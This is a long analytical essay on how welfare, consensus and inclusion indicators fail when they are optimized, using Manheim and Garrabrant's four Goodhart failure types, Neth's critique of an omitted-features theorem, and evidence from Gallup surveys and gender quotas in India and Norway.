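The theorem depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that every feature uses resources. Letting patients choose their own doctors costs money, but letting people choose their own religion may not, and an optimizer gains nothing by removing what is free. The second is that the optimizer can lower one feature without lowering the others. If people become less satisfied when they lose control over their lives, the survey already captures some of the loss, so the ministry gains less by cutting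 autonomy. The theorem is most worrying for losses that people adapt to or never notice.

An omitted feature can also reach its minimum without causing a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that their result is unsurprising and that the final state "may not even be suboptimal", as when the omitted feature hardly matters. They therefore prove a second theorem, which gives conditions under which optimization always does harm. The main condition, which Neth calls Compactness, is roughly that any large enough change to the world is either infeasible or very bad. If this holds and at least one omitted feature can fall low enough, maximizing the indicator eventually pushes true value below any given level.

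They illustrate this with a website that ranks posts for its users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the ranking system optimizes only the first two. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it started as the system sacrifices diversity and well-being. The same happens whichever two of the four features the designers include.

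### Worse than the best, or worse than before?

Neth accepts the theorem about omitted features but thinks that Compactness is the wrong way to explain why optimization does harm. A small example brings out the problem. Let x be measured life satisfaction and y be autonomy, which nobody measures. Neither can fall below 0, and the units are arbitrary, so these are not scores on the 10-point survey scale. The value of a state is x + y, and the budget requires that

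2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

So each further unit of either good takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best achievable state has about 3.32 units of each, for a total value of 6.64.

A ministry that begins at (3, 3) and wants only to raise x might take the following path.

| Satisfaction x | Autonomy y | Value x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
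| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the ministry spends unused money, and both satisfaction and total value rise. Once it has spent the budget, it can raise satisfaction only by giving up autonomy, and each equal gain in satisfaction requires a larger loss of autonomy than the last. The final 0.08 units of satisfaction require giving up a full unit of autonomy, but the indicator rises throughout.

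Now suppose the ministry starts at (2, 2), where value is 4. It still ends at (4.25, 0), but this time value rises by 0.25, so maximizing the indicator is better than doing nothing. Stopping at (4, 2), where value is 6, would have been far better.

Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why only one ministry ends up worse off. The second ministry is protected because autonomy cannot fall below 0. If it could fall to -1, the ministry would finish with a value of about 3.29, below its starting point. The condition is too weak in this respect, because the second theorem shows only that optimization would be harmful if things could get bad enough, and Neth objects that perhaps they cannot.

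Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes any measure of value that has a worst possible level. If value has a minimum, then every feasible state has at least that much value, including states in which some feature falls without limit, and Compactness rules this out. But a minimum does not prevent the harm. We can rescale x + y to lie between 0 and 1 without changing which states are better than others, and a ministry that maximizes x will still reach the same outcome. Anyone who thinks welfare runs from a worst possible life to a best possible one therefore needs a different condition.

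Neth proposes two conditions. The first, Minimal Balance, holds if every feasible state with the highest true value has at least one omitted feature above its lowest level. Maximizing the indicator drives all omitted features to their lowest levels, so under this condition it never reaches a state with the highest true value. Neth defends the condition by comparing features to people bargaining over a fixed sum, where a good settlement would normally give something to at least one person who was absent from the talks.

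The second, Actual Balance, compares outcomes with the present. It holds if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current state. Maximizing the indicator then eventually leaves people worse off than they were. In the example, no state without autonomy has a value above 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for the ministry that starts at 6 and fails for the one that starts at 4. Minimal Balance holds for both. Each ministry ends about 2.40 below the best feasible state, but the first ends 1.75 below its own starting point and the second ends 0.25 above its own.

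The new conditions also require less precision about value. Compactness depends on the numbers, so it can fail if one squeezes the scale as just described. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states as better or worse, which may have gaps, and Minimal Balance requires only the set of best states. This makes them easier to apply to moral goals, where people may agree that a society without any autonomy would be worse than their own but not know by how much.

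Actual Balance seems the more useful of the two for a ministry. Its officials can ask whether the index omits anything whose complete loss would be worse than the status quo, however high the index rose. If the index measures life satisfaction, many people would name autonomy, or knowing the truth about their own lives. The condition is more likely to hold where things are already fairly good, so a rich and free country has more to lose from maximizing an indicator than a country where most people have neither satisfaction nor autonomy.

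Neth concludes that decision procedures which maximize a measure of good consequences often defeat themselves in the long run, and gives cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism as examples. This conclusion seems somewhat broader than the mathematics supports. As Neth acknowledges, the theorem describes where optimization ends but not how fast it gets there. The ministry that began at (3, 3) fell below its starting point only after its indicator had covered four fifths of the distance to the maximum. A government that raises life satisfaction a little by reducing unemployment is probably still in the part of the table where value rises, though it could not tell from the indicator when it had left that part.

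### When everyone agrees

The consensus indicator can fail through regime change. Agreement among independent people is evidence for a claim, but very high agreement may have a different cause from moderate agreement, in which case it is much weaker evidence.

Imagine an ethics council that asks a number of judges whether a moral claim is true. Readers who dislike talk of moral truth can take "true" to mean that the claim would survive Kitcher's ideal conversation. Each judge endorses a true claim with probability 0.7 and a false one with probability 0.3, and the judges decide independently. Before hearing them, the council thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. There is also a 1 percent chance that something makes every judge say yes regardless, such as fear of punishment or a question with only one respectable answer. If all n judges say yes, Bayes' rule gives

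P(true) = (0.99 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.99 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.02).

| Judges, all saying yes | Confidence if pressure is impossible | Confidence with a 1% chance of pressure | Probability that there was pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 90% | 5% |
| 5 | 99% | 93% | 11% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 79% | 42% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 52% | 96% |

Confidence peaks at five judges and then declines almost to where it began, because honest unanimity becomes very rare in large groups. Twenty independent judges would all endorse a true claim only about once in 1,250 cases, whereas pressure occurs once in 100. When all 20 judges vote for a claim, pressure is therefore a much more likely explanation than honest agreement, and votes given under pressure contain no information about the claim.

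If regressional failure were the only problem, more agreement would still be better. Here, a council that accepts only unanimous claims from large panels does little better than it would by tossing a coin.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same effect using the example of a Roman pot dug up in Britain. A laboratory test for British clay is wrong 30 percent of the time, and 1 percent of pots come from workshops whose methods make the test positive 90 percent of the time, wherever the pot was made. Confidence that the pot is British peaks after five positive tests in a row, then falls back towards one half as more tests come back positive.

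They then apply the model to police line-ups, using error rates from an experiment in which witnesses missed the culprit 48 percent of the time. If 1 percent of line-ups are biased so strongly that 90 percent of witnesses pick the suspect, innocent or not, then no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95 percent certainty. Even if the bias affects only one line-up in 10,000, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

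A rule from ancient Jewish law seems to reflect the same idea. According to the Talmud, the Sanhedrin, which tried most capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted a defendant whom all the judges found guilty. Conviction required at least 13 votes and at least one dissenter. Gunn and colleagues show that under plausible error rates this rule would have made wrongful convictions considerably rarer, though they warn that judges who talk to one another are not independent, so the exact figures mean little. For decisions made by a threshold in such cases, they recommend setting an upper limit as well as a lower one.

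In the council's model, pressure always works, so a single dissenting vote would prove that there was none. That is unrealistic. If pressure instead produces a yes only 90 percent of the time, like the failure in the Roman pot model, 20 votes out of 20 give the council 62 percent confidence, 19 give it 78 percent, and 14 give it 99.8 percent. Fourteen is the number of votes expected for a true claim if the judges think for themselves.

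The results also depend on which claims people are pressured to endorse. If pressure is equally common for true and false claims, confidence falls to one half and no further. But governments and churches may have more reason to enforce agreement on claims that people would otherwise reject. If pressure is three times as common for false claims, 20 unanimous judges reduce the council's confidence to about 28 percent, so their agreement counts against the claim. If pressure is incomplete, and frightened people still endorse truths slightly more often than falsehoods, confidence falls at first but eventually rises again as the number of judges grows.

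One objection is that nearly everyone agrees torturing children for fun is wrong, and it would be absurd to become less sure of it because of that agreement. The model leaves out easy questions, which almost anyone who thinks freely answers correctly. Suppose that 10 percent of the council's questions are so easy that every judge answers correctly, while pressure still affects 1 percent. Twenty unanimous judges then justify about 92 percent confidence. When agreement is very high, confidence therefore depends mainly on how common easy questions are compared with pressure, and hardly on the number of judges.

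The council cannot make that comparison from a poll, since both kinds of question produce the same result. It would need other evidence, such as whether people who disagree can say so safely, or whether agreement persists in anonymous surveys and in countries with different governments. The same applies to Huemer's argument from the spread of liberal values. Growing agreement supports those values to the extent that people reached it freely, and near-unanimous agreement is not by itself better evidence than agreement with some visible dissent.

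### Can the moral circle grow too large?

The share of a group's members who hold full rights cannot exceed 100 percent, so this measure has a natural limit for any one group. The difficulty arises if an indicator counts how many kinds of being a society grants moral standing, or treats as mattering in their own right, because that number could keep rising after every human being and every sentient animal was included.

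In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell think that inclusion may be the most important type of moral progress, but they deny that expanding the moral circle is progress in itself. Contracting it can also be progress, as when people stop granting moral standing to sacred objects, rivers or organisms without feelings, at least if the old view imposed unacceptable burdens on beings who do matter. Fetishism, which they define as attributing human or superhuman powers to material objects, expands the circle but is a mistake, and sometimes a harmful one.

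They call moralities that exclude too much "truncated" and those that include too much "promiscuous", and add that truncation is often the worse error, since treating a person as a thing usually does more harm than treating a thing as a person. This justifies including doubtful cases, but not everything. If wrongly excluding a being is ten times as bad as wrongly including one, a society should include it whenever the probability that it has interests of its own exceeds one in eleven, a low threshold that would still exclude an ordinary stone.

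Greater inclusion may have looked so reliably like progress partly because the best-known cases, such as the abolition of slavery and the recognition of women's rights, began with moral circles that were far too small. In that range, almost any expansion was an improvement. *How the Moral Community Evolves* (Powell, Mikhalevich and Buchanan, 2021) describes evolved biases that lead people to deny moral standing, or grant a lower status, to beings that disgust or frighten them or seem unlike them. Such biases would make past societies err mostly on the side of exclusion. The historical cases are therefore weak evidence about what happens when most of the beings still excluded have no interests.

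A defender of the indicator can reply that no society is near that point, given how people treat farmed animals. This seems right for large mammals and birds, but the next candidates for inclusion are harder to judge. In *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, Ruiz (2026) mentions invertebrates, other animals whose sentience is uncertain and possibly digital minds, and suggests protecting them provisionally before anyone is sure. Provisional protection has the advantage of being reversible if it proves mistaken, but an indicator that counted only inclusions would record the reversal as a decline.

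An indicator of inclusion also omits how much weight each being's interests receive. Ruiz calls this the depth of the moral circle and distinguishes it from width, which is how many beings have any standing. Singer's view resembles a cylinder, in which comparable interests count equally whoever has them. Most people's view is closer to a cone, in which weight declines from family to strangers to animals. Both can include the same beings. Ruiz adds that women were rarely treated as having no standing, so much of their progress was in depth, which an indicator of width would have missed. A parliament could also raise such an indicator to its maximum by declaring that all animals matter while letting any human convenience outweigh their interests.

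If concern for others is a limited resource, the theorem about omitted features applies. A society that maximized width alone would spread its concern until each being received as little as possible. Buchanan and Powell describe a milder version, in which stronger commitments to outsiders weaken people's commitments to their own group to a morally unacceptable degree. In *Moral Progress for Better Apes*, May argues that inclusivity and equality can conflict, so a measure of one may rise at the expense of the other. Whether concern is limited in this way is an empirical question. Someone who learns to care about pigs may well become kinder to people too, in which case the trade-off the theorem assumes would not arise.

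Even a society that suspected its circle had grown too large might find this hard to confirm, because people also judge the goal less well far from familiar cases. Rival moral theories tend to diverge there too. Buchanan and Powell take up the political philosopher Gerald Gaus's argument about ideal societies. People can judge an ideal fairly well if it resembles their own society, but then the ideal probably reflects that society's prejudices. If it is very different, they don't know enough about what living there would be like to tell whether it is ideal. A society that gave every organism equal standing would be very different, as would one in which all people loved strangers as much as their own children.

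Buchanan and Powell conclude that it is generally better to make small improvements, which people can assess as they go. They admit that a society that only takes small steps may leave its worst injustices in place because nobody there recognises them. In their view, this risk is acceptable where disadvantaged people can speak and be taken seriously, and where the society tolerates bold experiments in other ways of living. Such experiments would also provide some experience of cases outside the ordinary range, which is missing when an indicator reaches high scores.

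## Causal failure: raising the indicator without raising the goal

Causal failure occurs when someone raises an indicator in a way that does nothing for the goal, and it can happen even at ordinary scores. Suppose a ministry raises a town's average life satisfaction score from 6.5 to 7.1 by changing the order of its survey questions. Plenty of towns score 7.1, and people there mostly live a little better than people in towns that score 6.5, but the new question order leaves nobody in this town better off.

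### Finding a high score or producing one

The foundation that compared 100 welfare programmes found one with a score of 2.80 and could expect it to deliver 2.24. Now suppose a ministry takes an average programme, with a score of 0, and rewords the survey until the score is 2.80. The programme still delivers 0. The foundation selected a programme by its score, so its expectation of 2.24 is E[G | M = 2.80]. The ministry intervened to change the score, so its result of 0 is E[G | do(M = 2.80)]. This notation, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means the average goal when somebody sets the score to 2.80.

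This is why Garrabrant's test works. If the regulator only selects, causal failure disappears, while the other three failures can remain.

The same survey flaw can lead to different types of failure, depending on what the regulator does. Suppose some towns' surveys ask about politics just before life satisfaction, and this lowers the answers. A foundation that selects towns by score will favour those whose surveys leave politics out. Manheim and Garrabrant class this as regressional failure as long as the overlooked cause behaves like ordinary noise. If a ministry instead removes the political questions and mistakes the higher scores for higher welfare, the failure is causal.

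A regulator can cause this failure without being mistaken about anything. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a correct model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Building enough windmills in one place slows the wind, and the model is no longer accurate.

### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three causal structures, according to where the regulator acts. In one, a shared cause influences both the goal and the indicator. For example, public belief in equality between the sexes probably leads voters to elect more women and governments to give women's interests more weight. Suppose belief has a variance of 1 across districts, and other, independent influences add a variance of 0.25 to women's seats and 0.25 to the weight given to their interests. The correlation between seats and weight is then 1/1.25, or 0.8. If a government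 campaign brings every district to the same high level of belief, both seats and weight rise. But the districts now differ only in the other influences, such as how local parties choose candidates, so the correlation falls to zero. A campaign that only halves the standard deviation of belief leaves a correlation of 0.5.

The campaign was a success, so this is the mildest of the three cases. The damage comes later, if the government keeps using women's seats to decide which districts need more help. Manheim and Garrabrant add that more extreme interventions of this type can be less effective than moderate ones.

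The regulator can also act on an intermediary, something through which the goal affects the indicator. People whose lives are going well tend to be hopeful about the future, and hopeful people probably rate their lives more highly. A ministry could pay for cheerful reports about the economy in the week before the survey. If welfare affected the answers only through hope, and the reports made everyone equally hopeful, the scores would rise but contain no information about welfare. In practice welfare also affects the answers in other ways, so the scores would still reflect it, but more weakly. The reports may also do some good, since hope is pleasant.

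Finally, the regulator can change only the indicator, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. Their example is a teacher who changes students' grades. Similarly, a government that wants a larger share of a minority to hold full rights could drop the right to own land from its official list of full rights. The share might rise from 60 to 100 percent in a day without any change in the minority's position.

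Causal failure does not occur when raising the indicator brings about the goal. If having more women in parliament leads it to take women's interests more seriously, a rule that puts more women there should work. A correlation cannot show which causal structure is right, but an experiment sometimes can.

### What a political question does to life satisfaction

The polling company Gallup accidentally ran a well-known experiment on a welfare indicator. From January 2008 it asked 1,000 Americans a day to rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. It was an election year, and interviewers asked about politics immediately before the ladder question. In January 2009 Gallup stopped asking a randomly chosen half of the sample the political questions. *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans* (Deaton 2012) reports that people who still got these questions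 rated their lives about 0.6 of a rung lower than those who didn't.

That is a very large effect for an average. Unemployed people placed themselves about 0.8 of a rung below people with full-time jobs, so roughly three quarters of the population would have to lose their jobs to lower the national average as much as the political questions did. The financial crisis had a far smaller effect. Deaton calculates that a rise of five percentage points in unemployment, together with a 5 percent fall in income, should lower the average by 0.06. With his correction for question order, the average fell from 7.07 in January 2008 to 6.99 in December 2010.

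Anyone reading the uncorrected series would have misjudged the recovery. On 6 April 2009 Gallup added a question between the political questions and the ladder question, asking whether people were satisfied with their personal lives. The gap between the two halves of the sample fell from 0.6 to less than 0.1, and the published average jumped by more than at any other time in the three years. Americans appeared to have more than recovered from the crisis while unemployment was still rising. Given the usual relation between national income and ladder scores, a real improvement of that size would have required income per person to more than double. Gallup later revised its average for 2008 from 6.5 to 6.8, and the share of Americans it classed as "thriving" from 45.1 to 48.9 percent.

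Anyone who can edit such a survey can therefore produce a rise that no realistic welfare policy could match, at almost no cost. A ministry with a score of 6.5 and a target of 7 could reach the target by moving one block of questions. A larger sample would not reveal the change, because the shift affects the whole sample. The only reliable check is to give a random part of the sample the old questionnaire, as Gallup did. This can happen without any dishonesty. An official might remove the political questions because respondents find them tedious, and the new version may well be a better measure, since people then think about their own lives and not about Congress. It would still be a mistake to read the difference between the two versions' scores as a change in welfare.

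Using the same questionnaire in every town only partly cancels out the effect when a foundation compares towns. Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, found that a question about the direction of the country lowered people's ratings of their own lives only if they disapproved of that direction. A town full of opponents of the government would therefore drop in the ranking after such a question, although life there had not changed. The political questions also made older people look better off relative to younger ones.

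Few effects of this kind seem to be as large as Deaton's. Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, reviews older experiments in which a good mood or an earlier question seemed to change reported life satisfaction greatly. The mood studies averaged only 11 people per group. Nine replications, each with five to ten times as many participants as the original, found an average effect less than a tenth as large. Lucas acknowledges Deaton's result as an exception, but stresses that a single buffer question nearly eliminated the effect.

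*How happy are you?*, a report on a large phone survey in Myanmar, describes an experiment that randomly placed the happiness questions at the beginning or end of the interview. People were 7 percentage points more likely to say they were happy when interviewers asked at the end. Changing from phone to web surveys can even reverse a comparison between age groups. *The Mental Health of the Young in Asia and the Middle East* reports that in seven countries loneliness, anxiety, depression and worry rise with age in phone interviews but fall with age in web surveys. Answers about physical health and unemployment show no such reversal.

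The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, advises statistical offices to put well-being questions near the start of a survey, and never directly after questions about income, politics or discrimination. It also recommends testing the old and new versions side by side on separate samples whenever the wording changes. These precautions are inexpensive and probably prevent most accidental failures, but a ministry can ignore them.

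### Seats reserved by rule

The inclusion indicator is harder to assess because a quota openly raises it and may also advance the goal. Countries that elect many women may already have been more equal, so comparing them with other countries does not show what a quota would do. India offers better evidence. A 1993 constitutional amendment requires women to head a third of village councils at any time, and in the states economists studied most closely, those councils were chosen effectively at random.

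*Women as Policy Makers* (Chattopadhyay and Duflo, 2004) compared councils whose headship was reserved for women with unreserved ones, in a sample of 265 from West Bengal and Rajasthan. It judged what each sex wanted from the requests and complaints that villagers had brought to their councils. Women in both states complained about drinking water more often than men did. In West Bengal, reserved councils built or repaired about 24 drinking-water facilities on average, compared with about 15 in the others, and reserved councils in Rajasthan also invested more in water. Reserved councils invested more in roads in West Bengal, where women complained about roads more often than men did, and less in Rajasthan, where women complained about them less often. So raising the indicator made councils respond more to what women asked for, and the women in charge do not seem to have simply spent more on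 everything.

Attitudes changed more slowly, and only in some respects. *Powerful Women* (Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2009) studied the same system in West Bengal after ten years. Where the law had reserved the headship in the two previous elections, nearly twice as many women stood for and won the post once it was open to everyone. Villagers also heard a recording of a leader's speech, read by either a man or a woman. Men in villages that had never had a reserved headship judged the leader less effective when the voice was a woman's, and this bias largely disappeared in villages with experience of women leaders. But villagers' stated preference for male leaders did not weaken. The quota therefore advanced the goal of getting people to judge women fairly, but did much less to make them equally happy to have a woman in charge.

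Later work in West Bengal found effects on the next generation. In *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls*, Beaman, Duflo and colleagues (2012) report that parents had lower ambitions for their daughters than for their sons, and that this gap was 20 percent smaller in villages with two terms of reserved leadership. The gap between teenage girls' and boys' own ambitions was 32 percent smaller, and the gap in their schooling had disappeared.

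Results elsewhere in India are less encouraging. Ban and Rao (2008), in *Tokenism or Agency?*, studied four southern states and found that women heads in reserved councils acted much like male heads in unreserved ones. The women did worse where upper castes owned most of the land, which suggests that a seat gives a woman less influence when others hold the power. The choice of measure also matters, because the quotas would look harmful if judged by recorded crime alone. In *The Power of Political Voice* (2012), Iyer, Mani and colleagues found that recorded crimes against women rose after Indian states introduced the quotas, and they attribute this mainly to women reporting more of the crimes they suffered.

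Norway's quota for company boards raised the indicator faster but did less for the wider goals. A law passed in 2003 required public limited companies to have at least 40 percent of each sex on their boards, and companies that refused could ultimately be dissolved. The share of women rose from under a tenth to 40 percent by 2008, though some companies avoided the rule by changing their legal form. Bertrand, Black and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking the Glass Ceiling?*, used data on companies and workers to trace what followed. All public companies had to reach the same share, so the researchers could compare those that started with few women, and had to change most, with those that had to change less.

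The new women directors were better qualified than the women who had served before the law, and the pay gap between men and women on boards narrowed considerably. The study found little effect beyond the boardroom. Seven years after the law took full effect, there was no robust evidence that other women in the affected companies had benefited, and no clear gain for similarly qualified women who had not joined a board. Nor did more women enrol in business degrees. Young women with business degrees did somewhat better early in their careers, but so did young women with science degrees, which makes the quota an unlikely explanation. Maida and Weber (2022), in *Female Leadership and Gender Gap within Firms*, studied a similar law in Italy and also found many more women on boards, but no increase in women among the companies' top executives or top earners in the first few years.

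The contrast with India probably has to do with what the posts involve. The head of a village council has a large say in where a well goes, whereas a company director is one of several part-time members of a board that seldom decides who gets promoted two levels down. Seven years may also be too short, since reserved leadership took two terms to make a difference to Indian voters.

Whether Norway's quota failed depends on why people count the women on company boards. Someone may treat women's share of seats as evidence of equality, assuming that companies that treat women fairly end up with more of them on the board. Because of the law, every company now has about 40 percent, whatever its managers think of women, so an investor looking for fair employers learns almost nothing from the figure. But many people regard a share of power as part of equality, and a board with hardly any women as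 unjust even if every other employee is content. On that view, the quota achieved some of the goal directly.

A simple formula makes the disagreement clearer. Let M be women's share of seats and R their treatment in all other respects, both on a scale from 0 to 100, and let equality be

G = w × M + (1 - w) × R,

where w, between 0 and 1, is how much representation matters in itself. A quota that raises M by 30 points and leaves R unchanged raises G by 30w. If w is 0, representation is only evidence and the gain is zero. If w is 0.5, the gain is 15 points. Bertrand and her colleagues' data are informative about R, but no employment data can determine w, because it is a moral judgment.

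An aid agency that ranks countries by women's share of parliamentary seats should not treat a share that resulted from a quota as the same evidence of equal attitudes as one that resulted from voters' free choices. It should also not dismiss the quota as cosmetic, because the Indian evidence shows that women in reserved posts can change what a government does.

### Agreement and independent judgment

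Agreement is evidence for a moral claim only to the extent that people judged it separately. The classic argument for this is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two answers, and each member independently has the same probability p of being right. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. With p = 0.6, a majority of 11 voters is right 75 percent of the time and a majority of 101 voters about 98 percent. If p is below one half, larger groups do worse, so with p = 0.4 a majority of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time. Applied to moral questions, the theorem assumes that there are right answers and that people are better than chance at finding them.

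Independence matters as much as accuracy. Suppose a million voters are split evenly among three commentators, and each voter repeats their commentator's opinion. If each commentator is independently right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right whenever at least two commentators are, which happens about 65 percent of the time, so the million voters are no more accurate than a committee of three. Partial dependence also greatly reduces accuracy. If the errors in people's estimates of a number have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the average of 1,000 estimates is only about as precise as the average of ten independent ones.

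The consensus indicator is therefore easy to raise without raising the goal. Imagine that 11 members of an ethics council vote privately on a claim, and each endorses true claims 60 percent of the time and false ones 40 percent. If the council begins with no view either way, a vote of 8 to 3 gives odds of 1.5⁵ to 1 in favour of the claim, or 88 percent confidence. When the chair announces the result, the three dissenters join the majority, without pressure or dishonesty, because they assume that the others know better. Measured agreement rises from 73 to 100 percent, but the new votes add no information, so the council should still be only 88 percent confident. Eleven independent votes in favour would have justified 99 percent.

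Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how seeing other people's estimates affects a group. They used factual questions so that the answers could be checked. 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, estimated six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for getting close. Between rounds, they saw the group's average estimate for some questions, everyone's estimates for others, and no estimates for the rest. They sat in separate cubicles and had no reason to conform.

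Seeing other people's estimates made the students' estimates much more alike but did not significantly reduce the group's error. The estimates also tended to shift so that the true value lay closer to the edge of their range, which made the range a worse guide to the true value. The students still became more confident than those who had not seen other people's estimates.

An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use in their analysis helps to explain these results. For any set of estimates,

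average individual error = collective error + diversity.

Individual error is the squared distance of an estimate from the truth, collective error is the squared distance of the group's average from the truth, and diversity is the variance of the estimates. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 140. Their average is 110, so the collective error is 100, the diversity is 600 and the average individual error is 700. After they talk, their guesses become 105, 110 and 115. The collective error is still 100, but the diversity has fallen to about 17 and the average individual error to about 117. The group's average is no more accurate than before, and the truth now lies outside the range of guesses.

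But Simon Farrell objected in a 2011 reply, *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, that each person's guess is now closer to the truth on average. If diversity falls and collective error stays the same, individual error must fall, so social influence helped the typical student. Lorenz and colleagues answered that individuals can improve while the group develops tunnel vision. Both points are correct, and which one matters depends on how people use the answers. Seeing other people's guesses helps a student who wants a good estimate, but it harms a council that takes the narrow range as a sign of certainty.

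The claim that the group did not improve is also weaker than the title suggests. In a footnote, Lorenz and colleagues report that collective error fell slightly under social influence, a result their significance tests partly supported. They attribute this to how they summarised the estimates. A few students guessed far too high, so the ordinary average of the first guesses about murders was 838, when the true number was 198. The researchers therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which reduces the influence of huge guesses and gave 174. But the students saw the ordinary average, which drew their estimates upwards. For these questions that happened to be towards the truth, but with other questions it could have made the group worse.

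Later work has mostly tried to establish when influence does harm. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduces the Zurich results in a mathematical model and concludes that whether influence is good or bad depends on how diverse and how accurate the group is at the start. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, ran online experiments in which groups became more accurate after exchanging estimates, provided that no member was much better connected than the rest. In groups with one central member, the outcome depended on whether that person was right. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (2020) notes that groups often do better when members can revise their votes after seeing the independent votes of others, but argues that influence does harm when people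 see others' votes before casting their own.

Moral questions may be more vulnerable to herding than questions about murder statistics. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that herding is stronger for opinions that have no definite right answer, though they did not test this. People answering moral questions also don't have facts to eventually correct them. Students who followed the group to a wrong figure found out after the fifth round, but someone who followed a majority on factory farming may never learn that the majority was wrong.

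Moral discussion can still raise agreement and the goal together. The students in Zurich exchanged only numbers, but people who discuss factory farming can also exchange reasons, such as a description of how the animals live. Someone who changes their mind because of a good reason has moved closer to what they would think in Kitcher's ideal conversation. A poll taken afterwards doesn't show who heard a reason and who heard only the result. If a council privately records every member's judgment and reasons before anyone speaks, it can let the discussion change people's minds and still know how much of the agreement they reached independently.

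## Adversarial failure: agents who respond to the indicator

The first three failures can occur with only a regulator. Adversarial failure also requires an agent who behaves differently because the regulator uses the indicator, like the mayors who try to raise their towns' scores once a foundation pays for high ones. The agent only needs to be able to affect the score and to have a different goal from the regulator, and need not be hostile or dishonest.

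### Agents with their own goals and agents with a reward

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two families of adversarial failure. In adversarial misalignment, an agent already has a goal and exploits the regulator's selection to achieve it. In a cobra effect, the regulator rewards high scores and so gives the agent a new reason to produce them.

Their model of adversarial misalignment, which they link to Campbell's law, has two equations. With the regulator's goal and indicator written as G and M as before, and the discrepancy as X, they are

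M = G + X

A = P × X.

P is how much an option contributes to the agent's own goal, and A is the score the agent uses to choose options after learning what the regulator measures.

For example, a foundation considers 160 towns and will fund those that score at least 7 on a welfare survey. True welfare is 6 in half of the towns and 7 in the other half. The survey is right in half the towns, one point too high in a quarter, and one point too low in a quarter. A building firm has agreed to build clinics at a fixed price in every town the foundation funds, and it would make a profit in half the towns and a loss in the rest. True welfare, the survey's error and whether the firm would make a profit are independent of one another. If the foundation surveys every town, 80 pass, with an average true welfare of 6.75, and the firm makes a profit in half of them.

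Now the foundation asks the firm, which knows the towns well, for a shortlist. The firm names the 20 profitable towns whose scores are too high and the 20 unprofitable towns whose scores are too low. The shortlist looks impartial, because the firm would lose money in half the towns on it. But the unprofitable towns all fail the threshold, so the foundation funds only the 20 profitable ones. Their average welfare is 6.5, the same as if the foundation had picked towns at random. The shortlist would have gained the firm nothing without the foundation's threshold, which removed the unprofitable half.

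Cobra effects are named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which British officials offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. In the model, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the score, M. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call a normal cobra effect, the agent acts on a cause of the score that the regulator had overlooked or assumed to be constant, such as the number of caged cobras. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent raises the score only by selection. For example, a charity that earns a bonus for satisfied clients could turn away depressed applicants, which would raise its average satisfaction score without making anyone more satisfied.

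An agent can produce each of the other three failures on purpose. Suppose the foundation offers a grant to every town with a score above 8.

- To produce a regressional failure, the mayor of a town with a true average of 7.6 could commission five honest surveys of 25 people each and submit the best one. If the standard error is 0.4, a single survey has a 16 percent chance of passing, and the best of five has a 58 percent chance.
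- For an extremal failure, a governor who may enter one town per region could choose a company town where the employer reads the answers and everyone says 10. The governor changes nothing there, but the scores have a different cause from scores elsewhere.
- A causal failure is easiest. The mayor could remove the political questions that come before the life satisfaction question, which in Gallup's American survey was worth about 0.6 points.

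The temptation also depends on how the reward is structured. With a fixed grant for scoring above 8, a mayor at 7.6 has a strong reason to try one of these tricks, while a mayor at 5 has almost none. A payment for each additional point would tempt both.

### Is this a separate kind of failure?

The mayor who submits the best of five surveys causes a failure that is both regressional and adversarial. The two categories can overlap because Manheim and Garrabrant define adversarial failure by who changes the statistical relation between M and G, and the other three failures by how that relation changes. A critic could say that adversarial failure is therefore not a fourth mechanism, and that the category is too broad to be useful, since it includes a firm with a clever shortlist, a nurse who rounds up a tally and a government that invents its statistics. Manheim and Garrabrant concede much of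 this when they write that agents can create failures through any of the other three mechanisms.

The category is still useful because an agent's response depends on the regulator's rule. The sampling error in a survey of 25 people is 0.4 regardless of the foundation's threshold or whether it is announced, but the mayor commissions five surveys only after hearing about the grant. Data from before the announcement therefore cannot show how large the discrepancy between M and G will be afterwards, even if the two matched closely in a pilot study.

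The remedies differ too. Surveying 1,000 people in each town would make the mayor's trick almost useless, and it would solve the problem completely if sampling error were the only cause. But a mayor who still wants the grant can then manipulate the order of the questions. When an agent is responding to the indicator, the regulator may have to change the reward, conceal the rule or have someone other than the mayor run the survey.

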